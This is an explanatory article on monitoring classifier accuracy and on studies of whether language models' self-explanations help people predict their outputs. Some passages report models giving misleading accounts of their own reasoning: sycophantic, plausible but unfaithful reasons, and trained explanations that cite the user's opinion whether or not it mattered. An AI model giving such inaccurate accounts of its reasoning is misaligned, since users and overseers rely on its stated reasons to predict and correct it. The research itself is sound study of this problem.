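Estimating a classifier's accuracy from its inputs and outputs alone requires an assumption about how they relate to the true answers. Suppose a lender's classifier approves the same 100 applications, with the same confidences, in a boom and in a recession. If 95 of the borrowers repay in the boom and only 70 in the recession, the approvals are 95 percent accurate in the first case and 70 percent in the second. No test based only on inputs and outputs can detect this difference. To detect it, the lender needs fresh labels, which are the true answers for recent cases.

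*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that no one can estimate a classifier's accuracy on new, unlabeled data without assuming something about how the data have changed. One sufficient assumption is that the new inputs all come from the range the classifier has already seen, and that the same input still has the same chance of belonging to each category. A recession breaks the second part, because loan applicants with the same finances become less likely to repay.

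Methods that rely on such assumptions can still be useful. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared ten of them using 1,444 trained models and 29 sets of shifted data. The methods worked for some kinds of change, such as artificially damaged images, but were unreliable across the more complicated changes that occur in practice.

With fresh labels, the lender can track errors directly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a test that continuously compares the classifier's running error with its error under normal conditions. The test raises an alarm if the running error is too far above normal, and it limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

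The labels may arrive too late, however. A lender may have to wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and it never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Small samples add to the delay. Suppose a classifier normally errs on 5 percent of cases, and the lender raises an alarm if it finds at least ten errors among 100 checked cases. The chance of a false alarm is about 3 percent. But if the error rate doubles to 10 percent, the lender will raise the alarm only 55 percent of the time.

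### Breaking down errors by subgroup

A single accuracy figure can hide a group of cases in which the classifier is usually wrong. For an experiment in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) simulated an AI that was 95 percent accurate on 20 ordinary cases, 40 percent accurate on five cases of one special type and 20 percent accurate on five of another. Its overall accuracy was 73 percent.

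To find groups of cases that the classifier often gets wrong, the developer divides labelled cases by features such as age or type of image and computes the accuracy in each group. This gives people a rule such as "the classifier is usually wrong about very short reviews". The rule identifies a visible property that people can look for in the next case, whereas low confidence might come from anything unusual about the input.

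A classifier's error rate on a rare group is hard to estimate. If it gets two of 20 cases wrong, its observed error rate is 10 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 32 percent. The problem gets worse as more groups are checked. Ten yes-or-no features, taken two at a time, define 180 groups, and some of them will have high observed error rates by chance. The developer should confirm a suspicious group on new cases before warning anyone about it.

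### Do people learn a classifier's habits?

In a different paper, *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested whether people can learn where a system errs from experience alone. Participants saw coloured shapes on an imaginary assembly line and decided whether each was defective. They could accept advice from an AI called Marvin or press a button that computed the right answer. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents, accepting bad advice cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. The true answers were random, so participants could earn a high score only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

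When Marvin's errors followed a simple rule, such as "wrong about small circles", people gradually learned it. One participant first learned to distrust small red circles, then small blue ones, and realised that colour didn't matter only after one more mistake. Scores were lower when the rule had two parts, such as "red squares or small circles", and generally fell as the shapes gained more features. Extra parts and features also make a classifier's own rule hard to follow.

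Irregular errors made learning harder. People still improved when Marvin was wrong about only some of the shapes that fitted the rule and right about all the others. They hardly improved when it was wrong about 85 percent of the shapes that fitted the rule and 15 percent of the others. This may be partly because they had little to gain by trusting Marvin. Accepting its advice on the other shapes, where it was right 85 percent of the time, earned an average of only 1 cent. Each version of the game had only 25 participants. The researchers also dropped the worst-performing quarter, so ordinary users may learn less than these results suggest.

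#### Predicting an image classifier

Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, tested forward simulation more directly by asking 149 people to predict whether a classifier would label each of 60 photographs as being about baseball. Participants learned the actual output after every prediction. After the first 20 photographs, half the participants also saw the four images that the classifier's network treated as most similar to each photograph.

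| Correct predictions out of 20 | First 20 photographs | Last 20 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 12.0 | 12.8 |
| With similar images in the last 40 | 12.3 | 14.3 |
| Always predicting the true category | 14.0 | 14.0 |

The similar images clearly helped. But the classifier was right about 14 of every 20 photographs, and people recognised baseball almost perfectly, so they could have scored about 14 by assuming it was always right. The group without similar images scored lower than this because they tried to guess the classifier's errors and often guessed wrong. The group with similar images scored only 0.3 points higher than they would have by assuming it was always right.

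Looking at the similar images also made people worse at recognising baseball themselves. Their accuracy fell from 98.9 percent to about 93 percent, while the other group stayed at about 98 percent. The researchers suggest people may have started to see the photographs as the classifier did. Someone who uses such images to predict a classifier's output should therefore first decide for themselves what the photograph shows.

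#### Telling people where it fails

If people are slow to learn a classifier's errors from experience, a developer can tell them about the errors. Cabrera and colleagues call a short statement of these errors a behaviour description. They gave 225 people one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. Some people worked alone, and some saw a simulated AI's output. Others saw both the output and a message such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance" whenever a case belonged to one of the two groups on which the AI performed poorly.

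When classifying reviews and birds, people with the AI and the descriptions were significantly more accurate than people working alone, but not significantly more accurate overall than people who had the AI without descriptions. The descriptions did help people correct one kind of error, in which the AI confused two species of woodpecker. For satellite images, the descriptions made no significant difference to overall accuracy, perhaps because people were already about 90 percent accurate without help.

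Surprisingly, the descriptions did not significantly improve people's accuracy at detecting fake reviews when the reviews had many exclamation marks. There were only two categories, so if the AI was right about 20 percent of these reviews, people could have been right about 80 percent by choosing the opposite of its output. People may need to be told what to do with an error rate, for instance "choose the opposite answer", as well as the rate itself.

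The researchers kept the descriptions few and short because people who see constant warnings start to ignore them. The descriptions did not significantly change how much people said they trusted the AI. As with perceived predictability, what people say about a system can differ from how well they use it.

#### Training people before they start

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag tried teaching people in advance when an AI would be right. Their simulated AI answered questions about Wikipedia passages and was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. For each of nine questions, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and the correct one, looked at similar questions and wrote down a lesson, such as "AI is good at music". They then took a test in which they could either answer each question themselves or let the AI answer it, without seeing the AI's answer first.

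Only 25 of the 50 people in this group wrote accurate lessons, although the rule was perfectly regular. The whole group scored 58.2 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 57.6 for people who had no teaching but could see the AI's answers. Those who wrote accurate lessons scored 62.8, and the others scored 53.5. Teaching may not explain the whole difference, because more careful participants may have learned more and answered better. Even people who wrote accurate lessons often failed to follow them.

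A later experiment replaced people's own lessons with ready-made ones. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, used a real model that looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs. They prepared the training in four steps:

1. Record how people do alone, and how often they rely on the model when they have it.
2. Search for groups of similar photographs in which people rely on the model too much or too little.
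3. Have a language model describe each group in words, using photographs outside the group for contrast.
4. Teach people these descriptions, with advice to use or ignore the model.

People with the model but without this training were right 77.2 percent of the time, slightly less often than people alone or the model alone. With the training they reached 82.6 percent, a significant improvement. Showing them the advice again during the test didn't help further. On a second task, multiple-choice questions with answers from GPT-3.5, the training had no effect. GPT-3.5's explanations often expressed uncertainty, so people may already have been alert to its errors.

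These experiments measured whether people relied on a system at the right times, and only Glasgow and colleagues asked them to predict its outputs. As in the experiments on explanations, people do best with a few simple rules they can recognise in a new case. Many people don't discover even a simple rule unless someone states it.

#### When an update undoes the learning

Suppose a classifier is right in 90 of 100 cases, and its user has learned exactly which ten it gets wrong. The user overrules those ten outputs and accepts the other 90. An update fixes all ten errors but introduces six new ones, raising the classifier's accuracy to 94 percent. The user still overrules it in the ten old cases and accepts all six new errors.

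Bansal and colleagues report that earlier experiments confirmed that a more accurate update can make people's decisions worse in this way. They recommend measuring an update's backward compatibility, the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. In the example, that share is 84 out of 90, or 93 percent. Developers can train a new version to avoid new errors, or at least tell users where those errors occur.

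### A sepsis predictor in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. In 2018 the American health-records company Epic released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The hospitals could set the score above which the model would alert staff.

Outside researchers then checked the model against the records of 27,697 patients. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported an area under the curve of 0.63. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who doesn't, so guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported a much higher figure. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the model also missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis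 and often raised false alarms.

Epic disputed the study, and part of the difference in results came from how each side defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition, based on billing codes, was imprecise and not meaningful to patients. A correct accuracy figure can therefore give doctors the wrong expectation if the definition of sepsis behind it doesn't match the cases they care about. Results also varied by hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside checks of the first model with areas under the curve from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

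Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. It did better than the first version everywhere, with an area under the curve between 0.82 and 0.92. But the threshold needed to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases differed greatly:

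| Health system | Threshold (scores run from 0 to 100) | Area under the curve | Alerts per sepsis case in the next 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 35 |
| Oregon | 29 | 0.85 | 26 |
| Emory | 37 | 0.90 | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 21 |

With these thresholds, a patient with a score of 30 would trigger an alert in Michigan and Oregon but not at Emory or MetroHealth. A doctor who moved between these sites would have to relearn which scores trigger alerts. Most alerts would also not be followed by sepsis within hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but a nurse who received one would still have little reason to expect sepsis that soon.

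The check also found patients for whom the model gave no usable warning. Epic advises ignoring scores from the first hour if a common blood test hasn't come back yet. In Michigan, 30 percent of patients with sepsis met the criteria for sepsis during that hour without a blood result, so they had no reliable score beforehand. A breakdown by age, sex, race and ethnicity showed no major differences beyond those associated with how common sepsis was in each group.

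Monitoring is also difficult because a model in use can change the data people judge it by. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection if doctors ordered certain tests and antibiotics. An alert may prompt doctors to order them, which would make the alert look more accurate than it was. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels after the new model came into use, which suggests that the effect was small here.

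### Legal duties to monitor

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires monitoring of systems it classes as high-risk, including most that assess people's creditworthiness. Providers must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime (Article 72), and organisations that use the system must monitor its operation according to the provider's instructions (Article 26). These requirements were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, so the date may have changed.

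No general federal law in the United States requires organisations to monitor their classifiers, and duties depend on the field. For example, Part 803 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires manufacturers of medical devices, including software that counts as a device, to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. A slow decline in accuracy could go unreported under this rule if nobody connected it to a particular injury. A rejected loan applicant would need the classifier's error rates to judge how likely the rejection was to be a mistake, but neither the American rule nor the two European articles requires anyone to give them to the applicant.

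## Do explanations written by language models help people predict them?

A language model, a neural network trained to continue text, can sort inputs into categories without training on the particular task. A lender could paste in a loan application, ask whether to approve it and why, and get an answer with reasons in ordinary sentences. Researchers call these reasons a self-explanation because the same model writes both them and the answer.

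Unlike a list of scores, sentences can describe an interaction between features ("late payments don't matter if the applicant has a guarantor") or state a rule that a reader can apply to the next applicant ("no approval without a steady income"). Heatmaps and word weights helped people most when a few recognisable cues determined the output, and a self-explanation could name those cues.

The reasons a language model gives for its answers are not guaranteed to be the real ones. According to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), self-explanations are unlikely to come from genuine introspection. The paper warns that made-up facts, biases or sycophancy (a tendency to write what the user wants to read) can produce coherent but misleading reasons. It also cites evidence that asking for an explanation can make a model's answers less accurate. A lender that asks for reasons only during testing may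 therefore get slightly different results in daily use.

### Dolphins and starfish

Suppose a user asks a model whether dolphins swim, and it answers "yes" because "all aquatic animals swim". The user will expect another "yes" for starfish. If the model answers "no", its explanation has given the user a false idea of how it behaves, although both answers are correct. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, use this example to illustrate a test that Chen and colleagues had introduced in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*:

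1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Another language model writes follow-up questions that the explanation seems to settle.
3. A reader infers the model's answer to each follow-up, or reports that the explanation doesn't settle it.
4. The researchers put the follow-ups to the model and compare its answers with the reader's.

Precision is the share of inferences drawn from an explanation that are correct. Generality measures the variety of follow-up questions the explanation answers. The two were unrelated in the experiments, so explanations that answered a wider variety of questions were no more or less likely to lead to correct inferences.

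Readers had to follow the explanation even where it was absurd. If a model's explanation was that omnivores can use chopsticks, readers had to infer that the model would answer "yes" when asked whether pigs can use them. Readers could use their own knowledge, such as the fact that pigs are omnivores, only to fill gaps in the explanation.

On yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning from general knowledge, people used a model's explanation of one answer to predict its answers to related questions. Their predictions were right about 77 percent of the time for GPT-3.5 and between 81 and 84 percent for GPT-4. In one failure, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork. That explanation implies that pork belly is also hard to find there, but GPT-4 answered "no" when asked whether it is.

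These figures don't show how much the explanations helped, because no one made predictions without them. The models answered about 76 percent of the original questions correctly, so someone who ignored the explanations and relied on general knowledge might have predicted nearly as well. But the readers did use the explanations, since precision fell from 83 to 38 percent when Chen and colleagues had a model generate explanations for the answer it had not chosen.

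People also rated the plausibility of each explanation, meaning how factually correct and coherent it seemed. They agreed moderately about which explanations were plausible, but plausibility had almost no correlation with precision (about 0.02). This suggests that training language models on human approval, as developers often do, could make their explanations more convincing without making them more useful for predicting the models' outputs.

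Limpijankit and colleagues extended the test to longer texts. When GPT-4 Turbo explained how it summarised news, 81 to 89 percent of the elements it had called important appeared in its summaries of other articles. For medical advice, the figure was only 51 to 59 percent, but it rose to 100 percent when the researchers gave the model its earlier explanation before it wrote the new text. A lender might therefore make a language model more predictable by including a good explanation in its instructions for every case.

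### An experiment with 28 people

Hong and Roth added the missing comparison between predictions made with and without explanations in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, published in January 2026. They told 28 volunteers about a "robot", which was GPT-4. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question, the robot's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted the robot's answer to the follow-up. They predicted first without the robot's explanation and then with it, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

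Explanations raised accuracy from 61.4 to 63.4 percent and mean confidence from 3.21 to 4.38. With explanations, people felt close to certain but were still wrong more than a third of the time. The table shows the results for each kind of follow-up, with 100 predictions per figure:

| Follow-up question | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written freely by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
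| Written freely by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written freely by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Changes an assumption ("if France had a president, not a king…") | 36% | 40% |
| Adds background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key word ("car" becomes "sports car") | 76% | 80% |
| Changes a quantity ("all birds" becomes "some birds") | 82% | 84% |

Explanations added an average of four points on the four controlled kinds of edit and nothing on the freely written questions. The differences between individual rows may be due to chance, since a gain of six points is only six answers. The kind of question mattered far more than whether people saw an explanation. When the follow-up changed an assumption, people did worse than random guessing, with or without an explanation.

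The volunteers also wrote down how they reached each prediction. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up question. One explanation mentioned a programme that gives free or cheaper school lunches to eligible pupils, and a volunteer used this to predict the answer to a question about guaranteed lunches. Explanations helped little when the follow-up changed a condition they hadn't covered. One explanation misled a volunteer by comparing postal workers with people in more dangerous jobs. The volunteer concluded that the robot would call police work dangerous, and abandoned a correct prediction.

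### Evidence that self-explanations help

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favourable conclusion using ordinary classification tasks. They turned rows from seven data tables into short descriptions, such as of a patient or an employee, and asked 18 language models to make a yes-or-no judgement about each one and explain it. A simulator, which is a language model standing in for a human reader, then predicted the model's judgement on another row from the same table that differed in at most two features.

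Earlier tests had often inserted random words or changed one thing at a time. Using real rows avoids impossible patients, and changing two features together gives interactions a chance to matter. The researchers compared predictions with and without the explanation, and reported the improvement as a share of the largest possible one:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

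If explanations raise a simulator's accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, they remove 9 of its 30 points of error, a normalised gain of 30 percent. Every model's explanations helped when the results were averaged over five simulators and 7,000 pairs of rows. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 points, and the normalised gain was between 11 and 37 percent. The gain differed greatly between tasks. It was 43 percent for diabetes but only 6 percent for moral dilemmas, and some combinations of model and task showed no clear gain.

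Between 5 and 15 percent of explanations, depending on the model, led all five simulators to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. A reader who relied on this principle would have predicted that it would also continue with the men and women exchanged, but it chose to swerve.

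Some wrong predictions are unavoidable, because a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Mayne and colleagues estimated this limit for two models by asking how well a predictor would do if it always knew the model's most likely answer. For Qwen3-32B, such a predictor would reach a normalised gain of 78 percent, while simulators reached 36 percent, so most of the shortfall comes from something other than randomness.

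#### Does a model know something about itself?

An explanation could help simply because it discusses the case sensibly. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family (Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5, for example) that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. They take this drop as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

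The same result also means that a model with no such knowledge could provide about nine tenths of the benefit. Two models that both diagnose heart disease in a patient have probably learned similar medical facts, so either one's reasons are a fair guide to how the other will answer. A lender could therefore ask a second model to explain the first one's decisions. The lender would lose little on average, but would learn least about how the first model differs from others.

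### Evidence that they don't

In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested explanations of much stranger behaviour. They ran language models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had an AI investigator look for unexpected responses. For each one, the investigator tried different edits to the prompt to find the cause.

A user's script contained a function that produced random numbers, with inputs named "max" and "min". Gemma-3-27B misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made the error in only one of 30. It had inferred the range from the names instead of the arithmetic.

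Each investigation produced claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. Five simulators judged the claims from the conversation alone, then with the model's own explanation of what it had done.

The explanations written by two Qwen models did not help the simulators predict them. The researchers then trained both models on the investigators' findings to name causes and the edits that would test those causes. The trained explanations helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest ones less accurate. Strong simulators could already predict well from the conversation, and the new explanations contained confident, specific statements that were often wrong.

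Another of the study's tests shows that training can teach a model to give the right kind of reason without teaching it when that reason is true. The models judged whether the writer of an online post had behaved badly, after the user had added an opinion. Before training, the smaller Qwen model hardly ever named the user's opinion as a reason for its verdict. After training, it named the opinion in 84 percent of the cases where the opinion had changed the verdict, and in 82 percent of those where it hadn't.

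After training on yes-or-no claims about themselves, both models could judge whether a given edit would change their behaviour about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 could from reading the conversation. In an experiment with two small models, each learned to predict the other as well as itself. This is evidence against models having privileged knowledge of themselves, at least for this task and amount of training.

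Tools that read a model's internal values can also produce explanations in words. Karvonen and colleagues gave a simulator three such tools. One answers questions about the values, another describes them in sentences, and the third lists active features with labels. None improved the simulator's predictions. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but seldom connected them. The tool that writes descriptions stated the causal link for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

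### Do the two results conflict?

| | Mayne and colleagues | Karvonen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour explained | Ordinary yes-or-no judgements about rows of a table | Unexpected responses to open-ended prompts |
| Change to the input | Up to two known features | An edit that an investigator thought might matter |
| Simulator's task | Predict the new judgement | Judge whether the edit changes the behaviour |
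| Effect of untrained explanations | 3.8 to 10.8 points more accurate | No gain |

The results are compatible because the two studies tested explanations of different things. A patient's description contains perhaps ten features, and a short explanation can cover most of those that might change. A long conversation contains many details that someone could edit, and an explanation may never mention the relevant one. Karvonen and colleagues also suggest that the different tasks may account for the different results.

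The choice of cases probably matters too. A language model can usually explain an ordinary judgement from general knowledge, whether or not it has access to its own workings. But general knowledge gives the wrong explanation for a mistake caused by the names of two inputs. Mayne and colleagues' result is therefore a better guide than Karvonen and colleagues' to how much self-explanations would help a lender with typical applications, though not with surprising errors. Researchers could separate the effects of task and case selection by looking for unexpected judgements within the tables and testing explanations of those.

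### Reasons in words and scores put into words

The scores from a feature attribution can also become a sentence, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentence". In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, published in June 2026, Hong and Roth compared sentences of this kind with self-explanations. Three language models answered questions about short passages or reported that the passage contained no answer. A simulator, GPT-5 mini, then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of answers it predicted exactly:

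| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most important sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Most important sentence and word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Reasons written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten fluently by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

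Explanations in words and explanations based on scores both varied in how much they helped. Naming the most important sentence helped much more than reasons the model gave after answering, but less than reasoning it wrote out before answering. Naming only the most important word did not help, perhaps because one word gives too little context. Rewriting the plain template in more fluent prose removed most of its benefit, even though the content came from the same attribution method.

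A model's written reasoning can reveal a habit that applies to other questions. One model wrote in its reasoning that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. Without this reasoning, the simulator predicted that the model would give a founding date for the eastern office, but with it, the simulator correctly predicted that the model would report no answer.

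Much of the benefit came from information about the passage rather than about the model. Llama's reasoning added 24 points when the simulator predicted Llama and an average of 18 when it predicted the other two models. In Chen and colleagues' experiments and Hong and Roth's January study, the follow-ups had no shared passage, so working through one question revealed less about the next. This may explain why reasoning before the answer had no clear advantage in those studies.

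### Language models in place of human readers

These results come from simulators, except for the tests with human readers by Chen and colleagues, Limpijankit and colleagues, and Hong and Roth. Researchers use simulators because studies with people are slow and expensive. In SimEvals, which Valerie Chen and colleagues proposed in 2022, researchers train a small model on the information that study participants would see, then give it the participants' task. Martin and colleagues later tried SimEvals on detecting fraudulent purchases. No explanation helped the trained model. This finding matched the earlier result for professional fraud analysts.

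In a related method, researchers train a student model to imitate a classifier, once with explanations and once without, and measure whether the explanations help it learn. Both methods measure what a program can learn from an explanation, which may be far more than a person can.

A language model can act as a simulator without special training, and it can read explanations written in prose. The evidence is mixed on whether it reads them as people do. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 agreed with human readers almost as well as the readers agreed with each other. In the January study, however, the simulator and the volunteers made the same yes-or-no prediction only about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if both had guessed at random.

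The January study's simulators also gained much more from explanations than people did. On average, a weaker simulator gained about 31 points, a stronger one gained 15, and the volunteers gained two. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, because the simulators could apparently decline to guess, while people had to answer every time. If a simulator declines less often when it has an explanation, its overall accuracy rises even if its guesses are no better.

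### Simulators that bypass the explanation

A simulator may also predict well without using the explanation. In September 2026, Poché and colleagues tested four language models as simulators of text classifiers. They gave each simulator examples of a classifier's outputs, with or without explanations, and had it predict the classifier's outputs on new texts. The simulators seemed mainly to be doing the classification themselves, which fits the team's finding that a description of the task and the category names can be enough to match most of a classifier's outputs.

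The explanations changed few predictions. On one collection of film reviews, the simulators gave the true category almost every time, regardless of what else they had seen. In a task about professions, one method described the concept for dentists with words such as "scholarship" and "professor", and counted that concept as evidence against the category. Another method used "dentistry" and "teeth". Simulators averaged 71 percent accuracy with either method's explanations. Telling a simulator to imitate the classifier generally lowered its accuracy.

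Explanations helped most on categories that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance. This fits the idea that simulators take a shortcut by solving the task themselves, because they have more reason to use an explanation when the task is hard. But it doesn't prove that they ignored explanations for other categories, since they may have read them and found nothing that changed their answers.

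Researchers can block the shortcut by replacing the category names with labels such as "Class 0". The simulator then has to learn from the examples and explanations which texts belong to each class. Poché and colleagues showed that this creates another shortcut. They invented an explanation that only names the hidden category, for instance by linking "Class 0" to "surgeon". It says nothing about how the classifier decides, yet it scored higher than every real explanation method they tested with hidden names. Once the explanation reveals that "Class 0" means surgeons, the simulator can go back to classifying the texts itself.

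#### What this does to the other results

The shortcut most undermines tests that report only accuracy with explanations. It affects Mayne and colleagues' result less, because simulators could also use it when they had no explanations, so the gain measures only what the explanations added. If the simulators partly ignored the explanations, the explanations could be even more useful than the reported gain suggests. A greater concern is that an explanation can improve a prediction by supplying medical facts the simulator lacked, without revealing anything particular to the model under test. Swapping in another model's explanation made predictions only slightly worse, which suggests that much of the gain comes from such facts.

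Bypassing could also produce a false negative, because a simulator that doesn't use an explanation can't gain from it. Karvonen and colleagues' simulators gained nothing from untrained explanations, but it seems more likely that those explanations contained little they could use. The trained explanations changed the simulators' predictions, and made the strongest simulators' predictions worse, so these simulators were capable of using an explanation.

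Poché and colleagues tested only simulators with up to 15 billion weights, which did not reason before answering, so larger models may behave differently. They recommend using several simulators, choosing unfamiliar or difficult tasks, including many of the classifier's errors, and comparing every method with an explanation that only reveals the category. These precautions would make it clearer whether an explanation contains information about the classifier, but not whether a loan officer would notice it, remember it and apply it to the right applicant. In the one experiment here that compared people's predictions with and without self-explanations, the predictions improved by two points with them.
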